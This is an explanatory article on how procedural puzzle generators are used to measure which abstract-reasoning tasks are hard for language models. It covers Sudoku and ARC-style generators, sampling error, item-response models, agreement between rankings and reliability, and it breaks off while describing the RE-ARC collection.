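# Difficulty profiles of puzzle generators: which abstract-reasoning tasks are hard for AI models, how this is measured, and why

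## Puzzle generators and difficulty profiles

A puzzle generator is a computer program that produces any number of puzzles of one type, each with an answer that a program can check. Sudoku apps and maze games use such programs. AI researchers use them to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots, which read and write text. A fixed test of a few hundred published questions becomes less useful over time because its questions and answers spread online and end up in the training data. A generator avoids this problem by producing new puzzles each time. It can also produce hundreds of puzzles of the same type, so a researcher can measure separately how often a model solves Sudokus and how often it solves mazes. A difficulty profile is a list of these success rates, one for each type of puzzle.

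### How a generator makes and marks a puzzle

The Sudoku generator in Puzzles, a free collection of small computer games, fills a whole grid at random according to the rules, then removes numbers for as long as a solver program can still complete the grid. Because the solver fills in only numbers that follow from the remaining ones, the finished puzzle has a single solution.

All the generator's random choices come from a random seed, a number or piece of text that starts the computer's sequence of random numbers. Reusing a seed reproduces the same puzzle, and a new seed gives a new one. Debian's *sgt-solo*, a command-line version of the same Sudoku program, accepts either a seed, or the number of puzzles to make and the parameters for making them. Parameters are the generator's settings, such as grid size or difficulty level. Each generated puzzle is called an instance.

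Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, released a library of more than 100 generators for language models, and one of them makes Sudokus on a 4×4 grid. Every row, every column and every 2×2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The default setting leaves between 8 and 12 cells empty. Here is an instance with 12 empty cells, and its solution:

```
4 _ _ _        4 2 1 3
_ 3 _ _        1 3 4 2
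_ 1 3 _        2 1 3 4
_ _ _ _        3 4 2 1
```

The top-left block already has a 4 and a 3, so its two gaps take 1 and 2. The second column has a 1 further down, so the 2 must go in the top row. The other cells can be filled the same way, without guessing.

Some settings in the library, such as the number of points in a network, change how much work a puzzle takes. Others change its structure, and a few change only its presentation, such as the names of variables. Stojanovski and colleagues classify the presentation settings as having no effect on difficulty. That is a reasonable assumption about the mathematics of a puzzle, but only testing can show whether it holds for a given language model.

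A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is right. For the Sudoku above, it could compare the answer with the stored solution. A maze may have several shortest routes, so the verifier has to follow the proposed moves and check that they reach the exit in the fewest steps. *RLVE* (2025), a paper on training models on generated problems, defines a "verifiable environment" as a triple *E* = (*I*, *P*, *R*), where *I* is a template for the question, *P* is the program that samples problems to fill the template, and *R* is the verifier. In the paper's example, the template is an instruction to sort a list of numbers. A whole number *d* sets the difficulty, and a larger *d* means a longer list.

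Most generators come with exact-match scoring, which counts an answer as right only if every part of it is right. A Sudoku with one wrong cell scores zero. A model's score can therefore fall as puzzles have more gaps, even if its accuracy on each cell stays the same. For example, a model that filled each empty cell correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 66% of puzzles with 8 gaps but only 54% of those with 12.

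### The ARC format, and what unique tasks cannot measure

Much of the research on abstract reasoning in AI uses a format that François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of 1,000 small puzzles called tasks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input grid, producing the entire output grid and determining its height and width. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which language models usually receive as digits. An answer is correct only if it matches the expected grid exactly. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, but the current rules, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues,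 2026), allow two.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a task with a rule so simple that a person sees it in seconds. Every grid is 3×3 with one grey cell in each row, and the position of the grey cell determines the colour of that row in the output.

Chollet made each task by hand and made each one unique. He wanted to test how well a system copes with a problem that neither it nor its developers had met, so practising for the test had to be impossible. If one master program had produced all the tasks, a developer could have reverse-engineered that program and solved everything at once. Reviewers for the harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, went further by comparing the candidate tasks and treating two of them as redundant if a single program would probably solve both (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-2*).

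The drawback is that the corpus cannot give a success rate for a type of task. Each rule occurs once, usually with one test grid, so a model's result on that rule is a single right or wrong answer. A model that fails the grey-cell task may have missed the rule, or found it and miscopied a cell. Running the model again on the same grid measures how consistently it solves that grid, not how well it handles the rule. Grouping tasks under headings such as "counting" combines rules that may differ greatly in difficulty.

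Results on individual tasks also vary between runs. Beger and colleagues gave 400 ARC tasks to five leading models and counted a task as passed only if the model could do five things with its rule, including writing it as a program and repairing a grid pair that broke it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another. It passed only 146 tasks both times, so the outcome changed for 81 tasks even though the totals were nearly equal.

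Chollet recognized part of this problem when he listed the corpus's weaknesses. He wrote that a score of 0 or 1 on a task "lacks granularity", and suggested giving each task its own example generator that would keep supplying new test grids until the test-taker answered reliably. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) provides such a generator for each of the 400 public training tasks, and *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) lists several later collections. In this literature, "verifier" has the slightly narrower meaning of a program that turns an input grid into the correct output grid, which the scorer then compares with the model's answer.

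Having one generator per rule answers the worry about a master program, but anyone who has the generator can still train a model on its output, and a high success rate may then reflect that training. Somebody also has to decide how much variation a "type" allows. A 3×3 grid with one grey cell per row allows only 27 arrangements. One of the later generators keeps to that format. Beger and colleagues point out that another lets the width vary and colours each row according to which third of it holds the odd cell. The original examples fit both rules, but these are arguably two puzzles, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. A success rate therefore measures performance on a generator as its author wrote it, and only loosely measures a model's grasp of an idea such as "position determines colour".

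### The profile and the average

Suppose a model *m* attempts *n* fresh instances from a generator *g*, at fixed settings, and solves *k* of them. The fraction *k*/*n* estimates *p*(*m*, *g*), the chance that the model solves a random instance from that generator at those settings. (How large *n* must be, and how to compare two models' lists, takes some statistics.) With *G* generators, the difficulty profile of the model is the list

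*p*(*m*, 1), *p*(*m*, 2), …, *p*(*m*, *G*),

where a low number marks a generator that is hard for this model. The aggregate score is the average of the list, its sum divided by *G*. Benchmarks usually report the average, and often nothing else.

An invented example shows what the average can conceal. Two models take a test made up of four generators, and these are their success rates:

| Generator (invented data) | Model A | Model B |
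|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 90% | 10% |
| Shortest path in a maze | 80% | 20% |
| Sorting a list of numbers | 20% | 80% |
| ARC-style grid rule | 10% | 90% |
| **Aggregate score** | **50%** | **50%** |

A user who knows only Model A's aggregate score will expect it to be right about half the time on any puzzle of this sort. They will waste effort double-checking its Sudokus, which are nearly always correct, and put far too much trust in its sorted lists, four out of five of which are wrong. A user who knows only Model B's aggregate score will make the opposite mistakes. Sending the Sudokus and mazes to A and the rest to B would get 85% right, compared with 50% for either model alone, but the aggregate scores make the two models look interchangeable.

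The average also depends on the choice of generators. Model A leads by 63% to 37% if the test omits the ARC-style grids, and Model B leads by the same margin if it omits the Sudokus. Real collections are similarly lopsided. The library of Stojanovski and colleagues has 32 generators under "algorithms" and 2 under "code", so a plain average over all its generators gives algorithms sixteen times the weight of code, whether or not anyone intended to treat algorithms as more important.

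Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, object to single scores on similar grounds. They argue that one score merges several questions, such as what a model has learned, which families of tasks account for the score, and how far the learning carries over to new conditions. They trained small models on generated ARC-style tasks and measured accuracy for each generator, to find out whether a rise in the average came from broad improvement or from a few families of tasks.

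Average scores on the original ARC tasks are also approaching the maximum. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports best scores, as of February 2026, of over 96% on the first version of the benchmark and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The best models now score at or near the maximum on most tasks, so any remaining differences between them are in the few tasks they fail.

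### Instance, generator, model

A claim that a model "can't do Sudoku" may be based on one failed puzzle. The model could have failed because that particular puzzle was hard, because Sudoku is hard for models generally, or because this model is weak. People often confuse these explanations, but each needs different evidence.

Puzzles from one generator can differ a good deal in difficulty even at identical settings. The Puzzles guide acknowledges this for its Sudoku program, which controls difficulty by limiting the skill of the solver that checks each grid. This guarantees, for example, that a puzzle is *at most* of intermediate difficulty. Guaranteeing that it is *at least* that difficult is much harder, because removing a single number often takes a grid straight from trivial to ambiguous, and the program has to discard it and start again. A generator that skipped this step and only counted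 empty cells would give trivial and demanding puzzles the same label. Hodel's ARC generators also have a difficulty control, based on how many rows, colours or objects a grid contains, which he calls "brittle to some degree". He also warns against confusing the ability to solve a harder example of a known task with the ability to solve a different task.

The difficulty of a generator is an average over its instances, and it means little without the settings. In Stojanovski and colleagues' easy configuration, the number-sorting puzzle has between 3 and 10 numbers; in the hard one, it has between 50 and 100. Sorting could be easier than Sudoku at one of these settings but not at the other. Difficulty also depends on who is solving. The Puzzles guide gives the example of Dominosa, a game about locating dominoes in a grid of numbers, which is easy for the program but pleasantly challenging for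 a person. When the guide's author plays, he uses kinds of reasoning that his own solver lacks. The solver gets by on simple deductions because it can search the entire grid for the next one, over and over, which a person finds tedious.

Researchers usually measure a model's ability by its average score across generators, which depends on the mix of generators, as Models A and B illustrate. To separate a model's ability from the difficulty of a generator and the difficulty of a single puzzle, they need to test several models on the same generators, with many puzzles from each. If every model fails one Sudoku and solves the others, that puzzle was hard. If every model does badly on Sudokus and well on mazes, the Sudoku generator is the harder one at those settings. If one model trails the others by a similar amount on every generator, that model is weaker.

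Models A and B fit none of these patterns. Both average 50% overall, and each generator also averages 50% across the two models, so neither model is better overall and no generator in the table is hard in itself. All the variation in scores comes from the pairing of model and generator, which statisticians call an interaction. If an invented Model C replaces B and scores 80%, 70%, 30% and 20% on the same four generators, C also averages 50%, but its scores put the generators in the same order as A's. It then starts to make sense to call the ARC-style grids hard without specifying a model.

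The first question about real models is whether they resemble A and C or A and B, that is, whether they share a ranking of generators from easy to hard. The second is what makes the hard ones hard, and the answer to the first suggests where to look. If the ranking is largely shared, the cause may lie in the puzzles, perhaps in the length of the answer, the number of steps that build on one another, or a spatial layout flattened into lines of text. If every model had its own ranking, differences in training would be the more likely explanation. Training could still be the cause of a shared ranking, because most language models learn from much the same text, and a type of puzzle that is rare in that text could be hard for all of them for that reason alone.

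## How to estimate a generator's difficulty and compare rankings across models

Models A, B and C are hypothetical, so their success rates are exact. A real model's success rate has to be estimated from *k* correct answers out of *n* puzzles, and another *n* puzzles from the same generator would give a slightly different *k*. Two models' difficulty rankings can therefore differ by chance alone. The first step in comparing rankings is to estimate the sampling error in each success rate.

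### How many puzzles per generator

The standard error of a success rate, roughly the typical distance between the estimate *k*/*n* and the true rate *p*, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At *p* = 0.5, where the standard error is largest, it is 11 percentage points for 20 puzzles and 5 points for 100. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so 10 correct answers out of 20 are consistent with any true rate from 28% to 72%. Halving the error takes four times as many puzzles. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies formulas of this kind by treating the questions in a test as a random sample from an imaginary, infinite pool. For a puzzle generator, the pool is real, and the program draws puzzles from it on request.

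The standard error formula fails when a model solves none or all of the puzzles. For a score of 0 out of 5, it gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the model is certain never to succeed. A direct calculation is more informative. A model with true success rate *p* fails five independent puzzles in a row with probability (1 − *p*)⁵, which drops to 2.5% only when *p* reaches 52%. A score of 0 out of 5 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 52%.

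Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson method, and it tends to give wide intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which put the upper limit for 0 out of 5 at 43% and 46% respectively. In their simulations, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They also point out that analysing a large benchmark's sub-tasks separately, as a difficulty profile requires, turns it into several small benchmarks.

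Telling two success rates apart takes more puzzles than estimating one. The number needed from each generator is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A researcher needs about 385 puzzles from each generator to tell a 50% generator from a 60% one, but only 91 from each to tell a 50% generator from a 70% one.

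Comparing two *models* on one generator takes fewer puzzles than comparing two generators, because both models can attempt the same puzzles. Miller recommends subtracting the scores puzzle by puzzle, which removes the effect of drawing an easy or a hard batch. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 193 shared puzzles give the same precision as 385 separate ones for each model. Two generators have no puzzles in common, so ranking them requires a larger sample, and few evaluators plan for this. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had run more than once. Only between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty. The Python library *evalci* (2026) now does most of the arithmetic.

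### Repeats and near-repeats

All of these formulas assume that the puzzles are independent draws. Suppose a researcher measures how well a model handles counting rules in ARC-style grids by testing it on 100 such rules, with 10 grids each. The 1,000 answers are not independent, because the model will probably solve most of a rule's grids if it has understood the rule, and will fail most of them if it has misread it.

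The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 if one answer under a rule gives no hint about the others, and 1 if all ten answers are always right or wrong together. With *m* answers per rule, the variance of the average grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,000/5.5 ≈ 182 independent ones. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is then 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 under the simple formula. Adding more grids under the same 100 rules hardly helps, because the effective number of answers cannot exceed 100/0.5 = 200. Spreading the same 1,000 grids over 200 rules, five to a rule, would raise the effective number to about 333.

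Whether grids form a cluster depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. If the goal is to estimate a model's success rate on one rule, ten grids from that rule's generator are ten independent samples, provided the model sees each grid in a separate prompt with its own examples. They form a cluster only when the researcher uses the rule to represent a wider family, such as "counting".

The correction is often large. Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Asking a model the same question again adds even less new information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

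Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, work out how to divide a fixed budget. Let σ_b² be the variance between puzzles in how solvable they are, and σ_w² the variance between attempts at the same puzzle. With *n* puzzles and *T* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*).

If the total number of attempts *nT* is fixed, so is the second term, and only a larger *n* reduces the first. When σ_b² is five times σ_w², 100 puzzles with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 puzzles with 40 attempts each. A simpler formula earlier in the same paper divides by all *nT* attempts as if they were independent, which gives standard errors that are too small. An ordinary benchmark limits *n* to the number of questions it contains, but a generator can always produce more puzzles, so one attempt at each new puzzle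 is the sensible default.

### One scale for models and generators

Percentages are awkward for comparing profiles, because a strong model's rates bunch up near 100%. Statisticians often convert them to logits, the natural logarithm of the odds: logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A rate of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 95% becomes about 3. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch built a model of test-taking on this scale in 1960. (A "model" in this sense is a formula fitted to data, and has nothing to do with language models.) For puzzle generators, it takes the count of correct answers *k* as a binomial draw from *n* attempts, with

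logit *p*(*m*, *g*) = θ_*m* − *b*_*g*.

The Rasch model gives each language model *m* one number for its ability, θ, and each generator *g* one number for its difficulty, *b*. For ten language models and 20 generators, it fits 200 success rates with 30 numbers. It can reproduce those rates only if the generators have the same order of difficulty for every language model, because a generator with a lower *b* is easier at any θ.

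Benchmarks that report a single total rely on this assumption, usually without mentioning it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that if the total score captures everything the answers reveal about ability, the answers must follow the Rasch model. Under that model, success on any one item is positively correlated with success on the others, so an item on which better models do worse probably has a wrong answer key. For a generator, the corresponding error would probably be in the verifier.

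To allow for models that differ in what they find hard, a researcher adds a term for each pairing of model and generator:

logit *p*(*m*, *g*) = θ_*m* − *b*_*g* + γ_*mg*.

The γ terms are the model-by-generator interaction. They sum to zero for each model and for each generator, so they capture only what ability and difficulty leave unexplained. For Models A and B, the interaction accounted for all the variation in the logits. Among the eight logits of Models A and C, it accounts for 5% of the variation, and differences between generators account for the other 95%. That 5% arises only because A's rates are more spread out than C's, and both models rank the generators in the same order.

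The size of the interaction therefore answers the question of whether difficulty is shared. If σ_*g*² is the variance of the generator difficulties and σ_*gm*² the variance of the interaction terms, the expected correlation between two models' true profiles is

σ_*g*² / (σ_*g*² + σ_*gm*²).

The correlation is 1 when there is no interaction and 0.5 when the two variances are equal. It approaches 0 as the interaction variance grows relative to the other.

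Sampling noise inflates the raw interaction, so it has to be subtracted before the interaction is interpreted. Suppose that after removing ability and difficulty, the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 20 puzzles per cell and rates near 50%, sampling noise alone contributes 11 points, and subtracting the variances leaves a true interaction of only about 4 points. With 100 puzzles per cell, the same 12 points would mean a true interaction of about 11 points. With one puzzle per cell, the true interaction couldn't be separated from the noise. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, ran each of nine reference models 40 times on every prompt so that they could tell random variation from a real failure of the Rasch model.

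Some departures from the Rasch model follow a simpler pattern than a free γ for every pairing. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fits a version in which each item also has a "discrimination", which measures how steeply success rises with ability. A stronger model still does better on every item, but a steep item may be harder than a shallow one for weak models and easier for strong ones. If puzzle generators behave like this, their difficulty rankings will be similar for two models of similar ability but not for a weak and a strong model, and the disagreement will depend more on the gap in ability than on who trained the models.

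Interactions between models and questions can also have mundane causes. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They placed models and questions on a map where a shorter distance between a model and a question means a better chance of success than the model's ability and the question's difficulty alone would predict. Two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction about three objects, which looks like a difference in skill.

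On the map, however, the 250 questions of a navigation task fell into two groups, according to whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". Some models tend to give one answer more than the other, so their scores depend partly on how often that answer is correct. Luo and colleagues estimated this bias and removed its effect from the scores. Two models whose totals had differed by 14 answers then moved hundreds of ranks in opposite directions. The data cover open models of the Llama 3 generation, so the size of these shifts may be different for current models. Such a bias has little effect on puzzles that require a whole grid as the answer. A generator of yes-or-no puzzles, however, should produce both answers equally often, and an evaluator should check accuracy on the "Yes" and "No" questions separately.

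### Item generators in psychology

Psychologists faced most of these problems earlier, with people as the test-takers. They too write programs that produce fresh questions ("items"), because exam questions leak. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a critical review, defines their terms. A template is called an item model, and the questions it produces are instances. Features that should change the difficulty are "radicals", and features that should change only the surface are "incidentals". Questions that differ only in incidentals are clones, and in theory are equally hard. Stojanovski and colleagues make much the same distinction between the difficulty settings and the presentation settings in their library. Psychologists treat the equal difficulty of clones as a hypothesis, and much of their work tests it.

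If radicals drive difficulty, it should be possible to predict how hard a question is before anyone attempts it. The Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer turned this idea into the linear logistic test model, which *Mental Rotation Performance* applies to puzzles about rotated shapes. It replaces the separate difficulty of each item in the Rasch model with a sum over features:

*b*_*i* = Σ_*j* *q*_*ij* η_*j*.

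Here *q*_*ij* records whether item *i* has feature *j* (or how much of it), and η_*j* is the difficulty that the feature adds. In *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty*, the baseline is an arithmetic sequence of whole numbers, which has a zero for every feature. Fractions, other operations and a second step each get a column of *q* values, and ten columns cover all 18 question types. Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, tested a generator designed around five mental operations and found that all five helped predict how hard the questions were for people.

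*Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank* describes psychologist Susan Embretson's cognitive design approach, in which the researcher starts with a theory of the mental steps a task requires, derives the features from it, and then writes the generator. The paper also uses a version of Fischer's formula with a leftover term for each item. The variance of these terms measures how much of the difficulty the theory has missed, which is a useful check on any claim to know why a type of puzzle is hard.

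Fischer's original formula treats clones as identical in difficulty. Glas and van der Linden, in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, gave up that assumption. In their item-family model, as Glas (2005), in *The impact of parameter estimation on computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, restates it, each clone's parameters come from a normal distribution that belongs to its parent item. Cut down to the Rasch case and applied to generators, this reads

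*b*_*gi* ~ Normal(*b*_*g*, τ_*g*²),

where *b*_*gi* is the difficulty of instance *i* from generator *g*, and τ_*g* is the spread within the family. Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, joined the two lines of work, with families that come from different combinations of design rules and a spread of difficulty inside each family.

For people, puzzles from the same family can vary little in difficulty. Jendryczko, Berkemeyer and Holling (2020) found in *Introducing a Computerized Figural Memory Test Based on Automatic Item Generation* that the amount of visual information explained most of the variation in difficulty, and that comparatively little remained between members of a family. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* applies a related model, with clones nested inside templates, to the pattern-completion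 puzzles common in intelligence tests. Clones that are about equally hard for people may still differ in difficulty for language models.

The spread of difficulty among a generator's instances matters for a difficulty profile even when only the average is of interest. If a model would solve the typical instance 88% of the time, and difficulty varies across instances with a standard deviation of 2 logits, the model's average success rate falls to about 78%, because hard instances lower the average more than easy ones can raise it. For a model that solves few of the typical instances, the same spread raises the average. A generator with very mixed output therefore appears harder than its typical instance when tested on strong models and easier when tested on weak ones, which is another reason rankings can differ between two models.

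### Measuring agreement between rankings

The usual measure of how far two models order the generators alike is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the *G* generators from easiest to hardest for each model, and let *d*_*g* be the difference between the two ranks of generator *g*. If there are no ties,

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*_*g*² / (*G*(*G*² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 for Models A and C, whose orders match, and −1 for A and B, whose orders are opposite. If the two middle generators were swapped in C's order, the correlation between A and C would be 0.8.

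For more than two models, Kendall's *W* summarizes the agreement in one number. Add up the ranks that each generator receives from all *M* models, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

*W* = 12*S* / (*M*²(*G*³ − *G*)).

*W* is 1 if every model gives the same order and 0 if all the totals are equal. It has a trap, which its relation to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of models makes visible:

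average *r* = (*MW* − 1)/(*M* − 1).

A *W* of 0.54 corresponds to an average correlation of just 0.08 with two models, which is almost no agreement, but 0.49 with eleven. Values of *W* from studies with different numbers of models are therefore not comparable, and the average correlation is safer to quote.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) uses both measures to test whether the same mathematics problems stay hard when translated into eleven languages. *W* was 0.54 and the average correlation was 0.50, with language pairs ranging from 0.72 (German and Russian) to 0.19 (French and Telugu). The paper also calculates how much each problem's rank changed between languages. Some of the 250 problems hardly moved, while others shifted by almost the full range. The same calculation for puzzle generators would show whether a middling correlation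 comes from small rank changes across all generators or from a few generators on which the models sharply disagree.

A low correlation can also come from too few puzzles. The reliability of a profile is the share of its variation that would reappear with fresh instances. To measure it, an evaluator can split each generator's instances into two random halves, calculate a profile from each half and correlate the two. Because each half gives a noisier profile than the full set, the correlation between them, *h*, understates the reliability of the full profile, which is 2*h*/(1 + *h*). Dhar and colleagues ran a similar check, but they split the pool of language models instead of the questions. With a generator, the evaluator can make a second batch of puzzles instead of splitting the first.

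Reliability depends on how much the generators differ in difficulty as well as on the number of puzzles. Suppose one model's true success rates average 50% across generators, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Reliability is then about 0.49 with five puzzles per generator, 0.79 with 20 and 0.95 with 100. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) works backwards from a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold, to find how many runs a comparison of AI agents needs. The same approach gives 21 puzzles per generator in this example, far fewer than the 385 needed to separate 50% from 60%, because a ranking can be broadly correct even if many neighbouring generators can't be reliably separated.

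Knowing the reliabilities, a researcher can estimate what the correlation would be without noise. The formula goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904:

true correlation ≈ observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

If two profiles correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.60/√(0.80 × 0.75), or about 0.77, so agreement that looked moderate is fairly strong. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations, and it can give values above 1 when the profiles are unreliable.

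It also assumes that the luck in one profile is independent of the luck in the other. If both models attempt the same 20 Sudokus and the batch happens to be easy, both scores rise, and the rankings agree more than they should. To test whether the generators rank alike for two models, the researcher can give each model its own batch, or correlate one model's scores on the first half of the puzzles with the other's scores on the second half. Shared puzzles are still the right choice for finding out which model is better at Sudoku.

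Adding more puzzles per generator doesn't make up for having too few generators. With 16 generators (the number of concepts in ConceptARC), a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.84. With 100 generators, the interval narrows to about 0.46 to 0.71.

Differences between models on parts of a benchmark call for the same caution. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current AI agents on repairing security flaws. The four best were within three points of one another overall, and the top agent varied across ten classes of flaw. But each class held only 17 to 40 tasks, so much of that variation could be due to chance. The agents ranked similarly on 100 public tasks and 150 unpublished ones (Spearman correlation 0.82), but a different agent came first on each set.

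### Floors and ceilings

Agreement between two models' rankings is hard to interpret when many success rates are close to 0% or 100%. If a model solves 15 of 20 generators almost perfectly, its results meaningfully rank only the other five. The order of those 15 depends on a few errors, so correlating it with another model's order mostly measures noise. Scores near the maximum can also hide differences between models. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Claude Opus model and a Qwen Plus model that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, but differed by more than 20 points on a harder successor.

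Extreme scores can also raise agreement. If two models both score 0% on the same ten generators and 100% on ten others, their Spearman correlation is 1, even though their scores don't show the order within either group. The evaluator may simply have chosen very hard settings for some generators and very easy ones for others. Tuning can lower agreement, because adjusting every generator until a reference model succeeds about half the time erases that model's ranking.

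Logits do not solve the problem, because a score of 0% or 100% has no finite logit and scores near those limits carry little information. As Hofmann and colleagues explain, the information an item gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks when the success rate *p* is 50%. At 95% it is about a fifth as large, so locating a generator on the scale equally precisely takes about five times as many puzzles. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only prompts on which at least one reference model succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time. Puzzle designers can similarly make the settings harder, as long as every model faces the same settings. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no puzzles also have a floor above zero, because guessing gets some answers right, about half of them in yes-or-no puzzles.

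### What to add: puzzles, models or generators

Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for tests with several sources of error, can help an evaluator decide how to spend money on more testing. A first study estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. A "decision study" then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has run yet.

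Suppose the aim is a ranking of generators that holds for language models in general. The generators are then the thing to measure, and the tested models are a sample from a larger population. With *M* models and *n* fresh instances for each pairing of model and generator, the reliability of the average ranking is

σ_*g*² / (σ_*g*² + σ_*gm*²/*M* + σ_*e*²/(*Mn*)),

where σ_*e*² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer around its expected rate. More instances shrink only the last term. More models shrink both. The table uses invented but plausible variances on the scale of success rates: 0.03 for generators, 0.01 for the interaction and 0.21 for a single answer.

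| Design (invented data) | Attempts per generator | Reliability as a ranking for models in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 20 instances | 20 | 0.59 |
| 1 model, 100 instances | 100 | 0.71 |
| 1 model, unlimited instances | unlimited | 0.75 |
| 5 models, 20 instances each | 100 | 0.88 |
| 5 models, 100 instances each | 500 | 0.93 |

With one model, reliability never exceeds 0.75, because that model's peculiarities affect every answer. Spreading the same 100 attempts over five models instead of one raises reliability from 0.71 to 0.88. Anand measured a similar ceiling in tests where one language model grades the answers of others. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, two graders with 30 prompts did as well as one grader with 77, and a single grader could not reach a reliability of 0.80 with any number of prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) found the same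 pattern in simulated essay-style ratings. Five runs of one model with one prompt raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

The answer is different when the evaluator wants the profile of one particular model, perhaps because a company is about to use it, since the interaction is then part of what they want to measure. In that case, the 20 instances in the first row give a reliability of 0.79, and more instances will keep improving it. Kishore makes the same distinction between treating models as "random" and as "fixed", and warns that the higher figure supports only the narrower claim about the particular models tested.

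Adding generators is the better choice when the evaluator wants to know how strongly two models agree, because the width of the interval around a correlation depends mainly on the number of generators. It also makes an aggregate score more precise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the error variance in average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that used the same budget for new questions and, once those ran out, for new prompt wordings.

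These calculations depend on accurate variance estimates, and few studies test enough models to get them. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Models from one company may also share training data and tendencies. When Anand compared open-weight graders, those from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as those from the same family. Five versions of one model therefore provide less evidence than five unrelated models, and a ranking they share may be specific to that family.

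## RE-ARC and ARC-TGI: hundreds of grid-transformation generators

ARC-style grid puzzles now have three large collections of generators, most of which reproduce the rules of Chollet's handmade tasks. Hodel published the oldest, RE-ARC, in 2024. It contains one Python function for each of the 400 public training tasks, typically about 40 lines long. Each call returns one input grid with its correct output, and every function can produce at least 10,000 different pairs. To build a puzzle, the user draws several pairs from the same function, shows most of them as examples and hides the output of the last.

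Chollet's examples for a task often share features that the rule does not need, such as a constant grid size or exactly three objects. Hodel let these features vary wherever he could, within ARC's usual limits on grid size and colours. To make an object, a typical function chooses how many cells it will have, grows a shape one neighbouring cell at a time, colours it and looks for a free spot on the grid. Where a rule is easier to undo than to apply, the function draws the output first and derives the input from it.

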